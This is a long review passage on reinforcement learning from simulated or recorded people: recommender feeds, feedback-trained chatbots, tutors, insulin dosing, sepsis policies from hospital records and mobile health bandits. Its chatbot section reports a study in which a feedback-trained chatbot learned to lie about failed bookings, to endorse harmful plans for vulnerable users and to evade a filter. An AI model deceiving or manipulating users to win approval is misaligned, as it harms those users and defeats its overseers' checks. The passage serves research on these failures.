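A company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so it would also have to estimate how they shift. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on simulated records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict tastes under new policies. The model correctly ranked the penalised long-horizon policy above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated how well the unpenalised policy would suit users' initial tastes, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. In this case, a company could have trusted the ranking but not the estimated size of the harm. Even to get the ranking, the researchers had to assume they knew how a person's choices reflect that person's tastes.

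### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

In both feed experiments the system gains by changing people, but a system can also gain by finding people who already reward the wrong thing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training.

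The researchers used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to generate about 128,000 opening situations in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky decisions, and political questions. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to give more answers like those users had approved of. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, for example, the booking tool failed and users could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

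At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many real people would value an uncomfortable truth, so they divided the therapy users into two groups. One group had background descriptions that suggested gullibility or over-dependence on the chatbot, and these users approved when it endorsed a harmful plan. The other group had descriptions that suggested independence, and these users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the trained chatbot encouraged their harmful plans and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

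The small share of susceptible users gives little protection because the chatbot can tell them apart from other users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmful answer gains one point of approval from a susceptible user and loses one from anybody else. A chatbot that gave harmful answers to everyone would lose 0.96 points per user on average. One that gave them only to the susceptible 2% would gain 0.02 points, with no disapproval from other users to offset the gain. The result depends on the assumptions that some users approve of answers that harm them and that the chatbot can identify those users from something in the conversation.

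The harmful behaviour did not depend on long-range planning, since conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the behaviour did not increase significantly.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. In the other remedy, a second language model filtered out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect.

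Chatbots that flatter released users are a related problem with a different kind of evidence, since there the users are real.

### How far the user model decides the result

An obvious objection is that these researchers built their results into their simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule under which opposing posts increase later clicks, and their system used it. Williams and colleagues told some simulated users to approve of bad advice, and their chatbot gave it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate.

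The objection is correct about the users but less so about the learning systems. Nobody programmed the feed to spend a quarter of the run showing people posts they would ignore. It had no representation of political opinion and received only clicks, yet a standard method still found a plan that sacrifices reward early to gain more later. The chatbot was not certain to learn harmful answers either. Its safety training worked against them, and the training method could find them only if the chatbot happened to produce something slightly harmful that a user then approved. The simulations add to the theory by providing evidence that ordinary training can find these strategies quickly.

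Williams and colleagues also reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of users to give such feedback. People may approve of an answer before its ill effects appear, or without seeing a tool error. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings from real people taught language models to mislead those raters, though the stakes were lower.

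This reply still leaves open how often the harm occurs. Four of Kasirzadeh and Evans's five simulated users could be polarised only because the researchers designed them that way, and the 2% in the chatbot experiment is also a setting, not an estimate. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have on preferences. Researchers can at least use simulations to identify what to measure. For the political feed, they need to measure how much one opposing post changes a real person's later clicks. If it has no effect, or if opposing posts moderate people instead, the three-phase policy loses clicks and training should not produce it.

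### Pupils who forget

In education, simulated pupils can mislead even when they aren't being used to look for harm. Developers use them to choose between ways of teaching, since testing on a program doesn't use up any child's lessons. But the policy that works best for simulated pupils can work poorly for real pupils who learn differently.

In a small invented example, changing the simulated pupil reverses the ranking of two tutoring policies. A tutor has six exercises to divide between two topics. Each exercise on a topic the pupil doesn't know has a one-in-two chance of teaching the pupil that topic, and the tutor can tell when it does. One policy stays on the first topic until the pupil has learned it, then spends the remaining exercises on the second. The other alternates between the topics throughout. One simulated pupil never forgets. The other is identical except that, during each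 exercise on one topic, the pupil has a one-in-five chance of forgetting the other topic if they knew it.

| Policy | Topics known at the end: pupil who never forgets | Topics known at the end: pupil who forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Finish one topic, then start the next | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| Alternate between topics | 1.75 | 1.40 |

An RL tutor that trained on the first pupil and could choose only between these two policies would learn to finish one topic at a time. Repeated tests on the same pupil would confirm that choice. The mistake may not show up in the records behind the simulation either. If a school's data come from single short lessons, both models of the pupil might fit them about equally well, because pupils had little time to forget.

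Developers can guard against errors in a simulated pupil by testing each policy on several plausible models and choosing one that does acceptably on all of them. This works only to the extent that at least one model resembles real pupils. If every model leaves out forgetting, the same wrong policy will do well on all of them. A policy that does well on every model is therefore worth testing in a trial with real students, while a gain that appears on only some models may be an artifact of those models.

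The same concern applies to tutors built from language models. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutors on a single simulated student that stays fixed throughout training, and rewards them for the student's gains on closely related problems. One of its research questions is whether the resulting policy carries over to other simulated students and judges or fits only those used in training.

### Insulin for simulated patients

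Simulated patients have a firmer basis than simulated readers, because physiologists can measure how glucose and insulin move through the body and describe that movement with equations. Researchers have used simulated patients both to look for harm and to test a remedy.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) applied RL to a bolus calculator, which works out how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar that can lead to confusion, coma and death. The researchers simulated a patient's metabolism and gave the algorithm records of days spent under an existing dosing policy. The algorithm had to use these records to find a better policy.

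The usual precaution is to penalise low blood sugar in the reward. The researchers tested an algorithm whose reward included this penalty. It estimated from the records how each available policy would perform and picked the one with the highest estimate, which was often a policy that made low blood sugar more common. When records are limited, some policies get high estimates by chance, and picking the highest estimate favours those policies. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

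Their alternative keeps the harm separate from the reward. The user of the algorithm defines a measure of undesirable behaviour and a tolerated probability of failure, δ (delta). The algorithm may replace the old policy only if it meets this condition:

Pr(the new policy increases the undesirable behaviour) ≤ δ

In the basic design, the algorithm uses one part of its data to find a promising candidate and the rest to test statistically whether that candidate is safe. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm rejects it and reports that it has found no solution. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language guide to the method, explains that the guarantee is probabilistic because an algorithm that had to be certain of doing no harm could never act.

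In 200 simulated trials, the constrained algorithm never adopted a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 200 is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

This is a statistical version of the safeguard that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, in which the system must keep whatever the reward omits at its present level. It has the same weakness, because somebody has to name what to protect. Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not address harms the user never considered. It would have protected the walking app users' sleep only if a designer had thought of sleep and found a way to measure it. The guarantee also covers the average amount of low blood sugar, not the amount on each day. It compares the new policy with the old one,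 so a patient whose old policy was dangerous could remain in danger. The researchers present the calculator as a proof of principle and say neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

The guarantee also assumes that future days will resemble the days in the records. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies with eight other RL methods that include safety limits. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others with different metabolisms. The targets were to keep blood sugar in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and to keep a standard risk index below 5. Seven of the methods met both targets on the training patient but missed both on the new patients, while the eighth did badly on all patients. For those seven, time in the healthy range fell by about ten percentage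 points on average with the new patients.

The researchers trained on a single patient, which is a severe test, because data on individual patients are scarce. A policy trained on many patients might lose less performance. Thomas's approach avoids some of the difficulty by learning from the person it will treat, but that person must first spend months on the old policy.

Kwon and colleagues added a "shield", a program that predicts the patient's blood sugar over the next two hours and steers the policy away from doses that look dangerous. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised time in the healthy range by about 14 percentage points for the two methods that improved most. With three of the eight methods, patients without pumps spent slightly more time in range, but their blood sugar swung more widely. The prediction program was also trained on the simulator that produced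 the test patients. Kwon and colleagues warn that events such as an unannounced meal or acute stress could make its forecasts wrong, and that the shield needs validation with real clinical data before anyone relies on it.

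## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the main cause of death in hospitals. It is much harder to simulate than diabetes, so researchers looking for a better treatment policy have mostly used records of what doctors did and which patients survived.

Policies learned from hospital records usually control two sepsis treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Fluids add volume to the bloodstream, and vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, mainly by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave organs short of blood, and excess fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs later. Doctors disagree on the best doses, and practice varies widely.

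Nobody would let software experiment on patients with sepsis, so these studies use offline RL, which learns from existing records. None of the learned policies was used to treat patients, so the harms are predictions that researchers made by comparing the policies' recommendations with the records.

### The standard set-up

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues built a typical version of the problem and tested how far its results could be trusted. They used the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each stay into 4-hour steps and summarised 47 features at each step, including vital signs and laboratory results.

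Each of the two treatments has five possible levels: none, and four bands covering the doses doctors had given. The software therefore has 25 combinations to choose from at every step. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

The records contain too many combinations of measurements for software to learn about each one separately, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to group similar moments, and treated each group as one state. The algorithm starts from a random guess. When they reran it four times with new random starts and 100 groups, the resulting policies chose the same treatment as the first policy only 26% of the time, give or take 5 points. Policies with 200 groups matched the first policy 14% of the time.

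Some of the disagreement may be between treatments that work about equally well. But the patients, the learning method and the reward were the same throughout, so an arbitrary technical step determined most of the recommendations.

### Little treatment for the sickest patients

The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure. Gottesman and colleagues attribute this to the hospital records. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway because they are so ill. The software therefore had many records in which aggressive treatment ended badly and none in which doctors had left a similar patient untreated, so it favored options that doctors rarely or never tried over treatments with known poor results.

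In another test, the researchers let the software control only intubation (putting a patient on a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

The policy that neglected the sickest patients would probably have lowered survival, which it was supposed to maximise, and this could not be detected from the records. This is not reward hacking, despite the resemblance, because reward hacking requires the proxy to go up. Equally alarming recommendations can have three different causes.

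If the reward is a *bad proxy*, such as 90-day survival when later recovery also matters, the policy actually increases the reward but leaves patients worse off. It would pass even a perfect trial that measured only the proxy, so the reward has to be changed.

When the problem is *missing data*, the reward may be fine, but the records include too few similar patients who received the treatment the policy recommends. More records help only if some doctors departed from the usual practice. Otherwise, designers have to stop the policy from choosing treatments for which they have no evidence.

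*Confounding* can occur even when the records contain plenty of examples of each treatment. It happens when the analysis leaves out something that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. In an invented example, 100 patients have identical measurements, but half look worse to doctors at the bedside. A drug lowers everyone's risk of death by 10 percentage points, and doctors give it mainly to the patients who look worse.

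| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who look worse | 40 patients, 20 deaths | 10 patients, 6 deaths |
| Patients who look better | 10 patients, 1 death | 40 patients, 8 deaths |
| What the software can see | 50 patients, 21 deaths (42%) | 50 patients, 14 deaths (28%) |

The drug helps both groups, but the software has only the last row to learn from, so it learns to withhold the drug. A million similar records would increase its confidence in the wrong answer. Assigning the drug at random would solve the problem, because patients who look worse and patients who look better would then be equally likely to receive it. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that a database contains every confounder, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of the disease.

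The intubation result has a fourth and simpler cause, which is that the designers left out the alternatives.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Researchers would like to catch such policies before anyone uses them. The usual method of off-policy evaluation is *importance sampling*, which estimates a new policy's score from those patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. The basic estimate is:

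V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

N is the number of patients, R is a patient's total reward and w is the weight given to that patient's history. To find the weight, researchers compute a ratio for every step and multiply the ratios together:

ratio at one step = (probability that the new policy chooses the recorded treatment) / (probability that doctors choose it)

Suppose the new policy always recommends one treatment in a given state, and doctors choose it half the time. A patient who received it has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 at that step, and so also represents a similar patient who received something else, whose ratio is 0. Because the ratios multiply over the stay, a single mismatch removes a patient from the estimate.

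The average stay in these data is 13 steps. If a fixed policy matches the doctor's choice with probability 0.5 at each step, the chance of a complete match over such a stay is 0.5¹³, or 1 in 8,192. Only about 2 of the 19,275 histories would match throughout, and each would count 8,192 times.

The test by Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients available, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients' histories averaged 3.7 steps, because shorter histories offer fewer chances for the doctors' choices to differ from the policy's. Even the evaluation of a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment could use only 167 patients.

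With so few usable patients, the basic estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, even though true scores could lie only between −100 and +100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which keeps the estimate in a sensible range but introduces bias. Under one weighted method, the policy with the best estimated score was never to give fluid or vasopressors.

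An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 patients, 60 are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 3 of them die. The other 40 are severely ill and all receive drugs, and 16 of them die. With +100 for each survivor and −100 for each death, the doctors' average score is 62. The estimate for "never treat" uses only the 60 untreated patients and comes to 90. If 32 of the severely ill patients would have died without the drugs, the policy's true score would be 30.

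One alternative, estimating from a model of how patients' conditions change, gave steadier but far too optimistic results. The doctors' policy scored about 30 and a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50, yet the model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70. Another alternative, weighted estimates that also used the model, favoured the learned policy, but its possible advantage vanished without the model.

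Some researchers checked the policy more directly by plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The plot for the learned policy was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero. A random policy and a policy of never treating produced the same shape, so the shape doesn't show that the learned policy is better. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap for almost any policy that usually recommends a small dose.

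Gottesman and colleagues recommended that researchers using hospital records keep the learned policies close to what doctors already do, have clinicians review the work at every stage, and check how many patients largely determine each estimate. They also suggested policies that offer several reasonable treatments, which would let more patient histories contribute to the estimates and leave the final choice to the doctor.

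### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy appeared later that year in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2018). Three of its five authors had also worked on the Gottesman paper. The study used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, divided into 4-hour steps, with 25 possible treatments and 750 patient states. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

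The researchers first counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each treatment, and converted these counts into probabilities. The software then used the probabilities to work out the best treatment for each state. It began with a random policy, calculated its value, switched to better treatments, and repeated the last two steps until no change improved the policy.

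The researchers took two precautions against problems described above. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could choose only treatments doctors had given reasonably often. They also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life.

The researchers built 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of its value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals in eRI, a separate database held by the medical device company Philips. eRI lacked data on 90-day survival, so they used survival to hospital discharge.

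| | Doctors | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value in eRI (median) | 56.9 | 84.5 |
| Share of time with vasopressors | 17% | 30% |
| Intravenous fluid | More | Less |

Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that its value was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians, and that the system still needed clinical trials.

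A score of 84.5 is hard to take literally. Ignoring discounting, it would mean that about 8% of patients died, but hospital mortality in eRI was 16.4%. The paper does not claim that better dosing would halve deaths, and it notes that all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed. Much of the gap between the two scores probably comes from how the researchers estimated them.

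They used weighted importance sampling. When scoring the policy, they assumed it would choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time, so that no patient had a weight of exactly zero. This adjustment has limited benefit, because a single mismatch can still greatly reduce a patient's weight. For example, if doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time and a particular alternative a quarter of the time, and the 24 alternatives share the 1% equally, then receiving that alternative once makes a patient's weight about 1,200 times smaller than receiving the recommended treatment would.

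Choosing the best of 500 versions also favours those that scored well by luck. The test in eRI guards against luck in the first database, but it used the same estimator and so could have the same bias. The evidence from matched doses has the same weakness that Gottesman and colleagues found in their U-shaped plots.

### The dispute over the "no drugs" policy

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They wrote that this "does not pass the smell test" and argued that if the method preferred no treatment for patients with sepsis, something was wrong with either the model or the way it was scored.

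Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis*, accepted the result but disputed what it implied. The estimate for "no drugs" excludes anyone who received a drug, so it is based only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI policy could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. If a bias towards healthy patients had driven the policy, it would mostly have recommended no drugs.

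This explains the "no drugs" score but only partly defends the AI policy's own score. Even if a policy recommends plenty of drugs, its estimate can rest on a small, unusual group of patients whose doctors happened to agree with it. To rule this out, we would need to know how many patients carried most of the weight and how ill they were. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommendation. That is good evidence that the policy avoided treatments nobody uses, but a doctor who agrees 5% of the time will agree at three steps in a row in only about one in 8,000 histories.

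Jeter and colleagues made a related objection. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score. If the AI policy would have treated the patient differently, the same death hardly affects its score, so a policy could score well by departing from the doctors' choices whenever a patient is likely to die. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when two policies differ, the records provide little evidence about either, whichever was right, and that there was no sign of the AI policy favouring the least sick patients. Jeter and colleagues overstated part of their objection by describing importance sampling as part of the training, when Komorowski and colleagues used it only to choose among finished policies and to score the chosen one.

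The critics had also asked for evidence that the table of probabilities fitted real patients. Komorowski and colleagues used it to generate 2.5 million artificial patient histories, in which mortality was 22.47%, close to the 22.5% in the data. Because the artificial patients were treated according to the doctors' policy, this shows that the model reproduces ordinary care, but not how well it predicts what happens when treatment changes.

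Jeter and colleagues also objected to the design of the reward. They wanted it to include short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure, because fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within hours. Komorowski and colleagues answered that nobody knows the best blood pressure target for each patient, and that treatments which improve such measures can worsen long-term survival. In effect, they were arguing that doctors already focus too much on these measures. They based the reward on survival because it is what matters to patients.

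The critics had a stronger objection to the 4-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary may then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and software could learn from this to give the drug to patients who do not need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, later found that policies learned with 1-hour and 2-hour steps performed best overall, though they too had to judge performance from records.

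The remaining points were narrower.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A reconstruction of the system recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure | It used a different model and only 5,366 patients, and the example was a single unusual patient |
| About two-thirds of patients never received a vasopressor, so they did not need the software | Knowing when to start a drug is among the hardest decisions, so the data must include patients who did not get one |
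| Giving too little fluid seemed to raise deaths sharply in MIMIC-III but not in eRI | The MIMIC-III test group was much smaller, and trials have not settled whether restricting fluid is harmful |
| Only about 2% of the eRI database reached the final analysis | Many hospitals did not record infusion rates reliably, so excluding them was the cautious choice |
| The analysis of which measurements mattered does not explain individual doses | Agreed; it was meant to compare the two policies overall |

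Komorowski and colleagues pointed out a limitation of their plot of mortality against dose gaps. The plot used each patient's average gap, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

The developers also accepted that the system could have learned some incorrect decisions, and described it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. The critics had warned that it could cause great harm if hospitals used it, but the developers had not proposed that use at that stage.

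### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later trained an RL policy for a narrower decision, namely when to add a second vasopressor in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors normally start with norepinephrine, and guidelines give little advice on when to add the second drug, vasopressin. The study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), appeared in JAMA.

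The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The design avoids some weaknesses in the earlier work. Each step lasts one hour, and the only choice is whether to start vasopressin. The reward combines in-hospital death with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker that tends to rise when circulation is failing.

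In the outside hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The policy would also have started it earlier, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Its estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, care that matched the policy was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

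Confounding remains the main concern. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. A team that drains an abscess quickly may also start vasopressin early, and the patient may survive because of the drainage rather than the vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vasopressin could reflect closer attention from staff.

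The reported *E-value* was 1.46, meaning that such a hidden factor could explain away the whole result if it were associated with both following the policy and surviving by a ratio of about 1.46 each. In the standard calculation for a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio is 0.90, which is inverted to get a risk ratio of 1.11. The E-value is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or about 1.46. By the same formula, ratios of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant. Those are modest associations for something as important as controlling the infection.

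Other checks gave mixed results. Matching the policy was not significantly associated with whether death fell in an odd or even hour, a meaningless outcome that should show no association. But when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and the interval included 1. The association also lost statistical significance with 2-hour steps, and again when every part of the reward had equal weight.

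That last result matters because parts of the reward may favour vasopressin almost automatically. The drug raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, and the reward counts both. A policy could score higher by starting vasopressin widely even if no additional patient survived. The adjusted analysis of deaths offers some protection against this because it did not measure benefit by the combined reward, but it is also the analysis most exposed to confounding. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials should come before any bedside use.

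### Other checks on records, and the evidence ladder

Later work on MIMIC-III shows that the choice of estimator can still determine whether one policy appears better than another. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous treatment with never giving it, using a score on which lower numbers mean less organ failure. One estimator scored the two policies at 66.3 and 67.2, with overlapping confidence intervals. Another, which allows for treatment decisions not recorded in the data, scored them at 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals well apart. The second result is more plausible clinically, but it depends on assumptions about what is missing from the records. In a broader test, *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in which the results of RL methods varied with the scoring method and the set-up, and were sometimes worse than those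 of random policies.

A policy is easier to evaluate if it stays close to what doctors do, as Gottesman and colleagues advised. But *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that software can copy harmful patterns, such as the withdrawal of treatment when a patient moves to comfort care. Common measures may score this copying highly because they are based on how closely the software imitates doctors. The paper proposes altering a recorded patient's vital signs and checking whether the recommendation changes as sepsis guidelines would require. This test can expose a policy that ignores falling blood pressure, but it cannot show that a policy which follows the guidelines will save more lives than doctors do.

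*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a narrative review with no new patient data, arranges the evidence a medical policy needs into six stages, or rungs. The first two columns of the table below summarise the ladder, and the third places the sepsis studies on it.

| Rung | Question | Evidence from sepsis records |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem reflect real clinical decisions? | Researchers still dispute the length of a step and the choice of reward |
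| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Untreated severe cases are rare, and important reasons for treatment go unrecorded |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | The AI Clinician and the vasopressin policy both scored above doctors |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | The vasopressin result weakened under several changes to the design |
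| Prospective study | Does the policy help when staff use it? | Records cannot answer this |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Records made before launch cannot answer this |

Each rung depends on the ones below it, so a high score at the third adds little if the records could not support the comparison. Zhao recommends that studies use at least two kinds of estimator and report any disagreement as a finding. Agreement is only partly reassuring, because both estimators can be wrong for the same reason. For example, if the database doesn't record doctors' reasons for treating, neither estimator can take them into account.

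Zhao also argues that a study based on records is an early result, not a failed trial, and that the mistake is to describe a high estimated score as a clinical improvement. By the same standard, a dangerous recommendation found in the records is a reason to hold back a policy, but it does not show how many people would be harmed. That number also depends on whether doctors accept, change or ignore the advice. Researchers have begun to examine this in bedside tests of the AI Clinician and experiments with physicians.

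## Trials with patients and clinicians

Three health programmes have run trials of learned policies for messages and phone calls, where a bad decision usually causes a little annoyance. All three reward the policy for a behaviour (walking, brushing or listening) as a stand-in for health. For sepsis, researchers have tested how doctors respond to advice about past patients.

### HeartSteps and the micro-randomised trial

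HeartSteps, the walking app, began with a six-week study of 44 sedentary adults. The researchers ran a *micro-randomised trial*, in which they randomised each message instead of assigning each person to one treatment for the whole study. At each decision point, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 (*Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, 2025). The researchers compared how many steps people took in the next 30 minutes with and without a suggestion.

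Each person faced at least 210 of these decisions, five a day for 42 days, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018). That makes more than 9,000 decisions, whereas a conventional trial of 44 people would compare two groups of 22. The method suits messages because their effects should appear quickly, so researchers can compare each person with themselves many times. It is less suited to slow effects. If a message only leads someone to take their evening walk in the afternoon, the 30-minute step count rises but the day's total doesn't.

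On average, the activity suggestions increased steps in the next half hour. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) reports that suggestions to take a walk had a larger effect than suggestions to break up sitting with a brief movement. The effect declined over the study.

That first version did not learn. The next three used a bandit with *Thompson sampling*. The bandit estimates how much a suggestion would help this user in this context, and how uncertain that estimate is. From these it calculates the probability that sending the suggestion is better than not sending it, and sends it with that probability. If the probability is 80%, it sends the suggestion eight times in ten. This randomness lets the bandit explore, and lets researchers analyse the results much as they would a micro-randomised trial. The reward is the logarithm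 of the steps in the next 30 minutes, which keeps one long walk from dominating what the bandit learns. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists the three trials.

| Version | Participants | Place | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 59 cardiac patients | Seattle | 6 months |
| v3 | 60 cardiac patients | Seattle | 9 months |
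| v4 | 79 overweight, sedentary adults | Southern California | 12 months |

*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports a pilot of the learning version with eight users, who wore a tracker for a week before the app began sending suggestions. In later weeks, they took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision point than in the first week, and seven of the eight improved. But the pilot had no control group, so the change could also have come from other parts of the app, the weather or the enthusiasm of people who had just joined a study.

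It is also hard to tell whether the bandit learned anything about individual users. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) show records in which it seems to have. The bandit soon favoured sending suggestions to one user in every situation, and to another mainly at times of day when that person's recent step counts had been steady. Such patterns can arise by luck, because the bandit acts partly at random and learns from what follows. Ghosh and colleagues therefore simulate users for whom there is nothing to personalise, rerun the bandit on them many times, and count how often equally striking patterns appear. If they appear often, the original pattern is weak evidence of learning.

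None of this establishes that HeartSteps improves health. A registry entry for the app, reproduced by Syfrah, lists three outcomes: steps in 30 minutes, steps in a day, and moderate or vigorous activity. More walking probably helps most of these people, but the outcomes include neither heart health nor possible harms from the prompts, such as lost sleep. Under the protocol for the year-long trial, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, everyone gets the app, so the trial cannot compare users with non-users. A trial of 79 people could also miss rare injuries. Even if none of them fell on a prompted walk, the true rate of such falls could be nearly 4%.

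The developers are already revising the reward for the fifth deployment. In an early plan described by Gazi and colleagues, the reward is a person's daily commitment to being active, and the system also tracks engagement with the app. To prepare, researchers ran a three-month trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients in which each suggestion was decided at random. According to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), they are using the data to build simulated patients and initial estimates for a future RL trial.

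Results from one group may not carry over to another. Xu and colleagues found that the Seattle participants walked most around midday, while those in Southern California, studied after the pandemic began, walked most in the morning and late afternoon.

### Oralytics and the cost of a prompt

Oralytics prompts people at risk of dental disease to look after their teeth. An electric toothbrush records how they brush. An hour before their usual morning and evening brushing, a bandit algorithm decides whether to send a prompt, based on the time of day, their recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and their recent use of the app.

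*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) gives the measure of brushing quality:

quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180

The designers put a limit in the formula to prevent a form of reward hacking. Without it, the bandit would be rewarded for encouraging people to brush for as long as possible.

They also foresaw that prompts could become a nuisance. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, designed a reward that counts user burden against brushing quality. In outline:

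reward = brushing quality − cost of burdening the user

A bandit algorithm ignores the harm a prompt can do to later brushing sessions unless the designers subtract a penalty for it from the immediate reward. With the penalty, the bandit sends prompts somewhat more sparingly, as a system that planned further ahead would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt adds five seconds of good brushing. If the penalty is two seconds when a person has had few recent prompts and eight when they have had many, the prompt is worth sending only in the first case.

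The toothbrush doesn't measure how burdensome the prompts are, so the designers have to choose the penalty for sending each prompt themselves. If they set it too low, the app annoys people with too many prompts, and if they set it too high, the app withholds useful ones.

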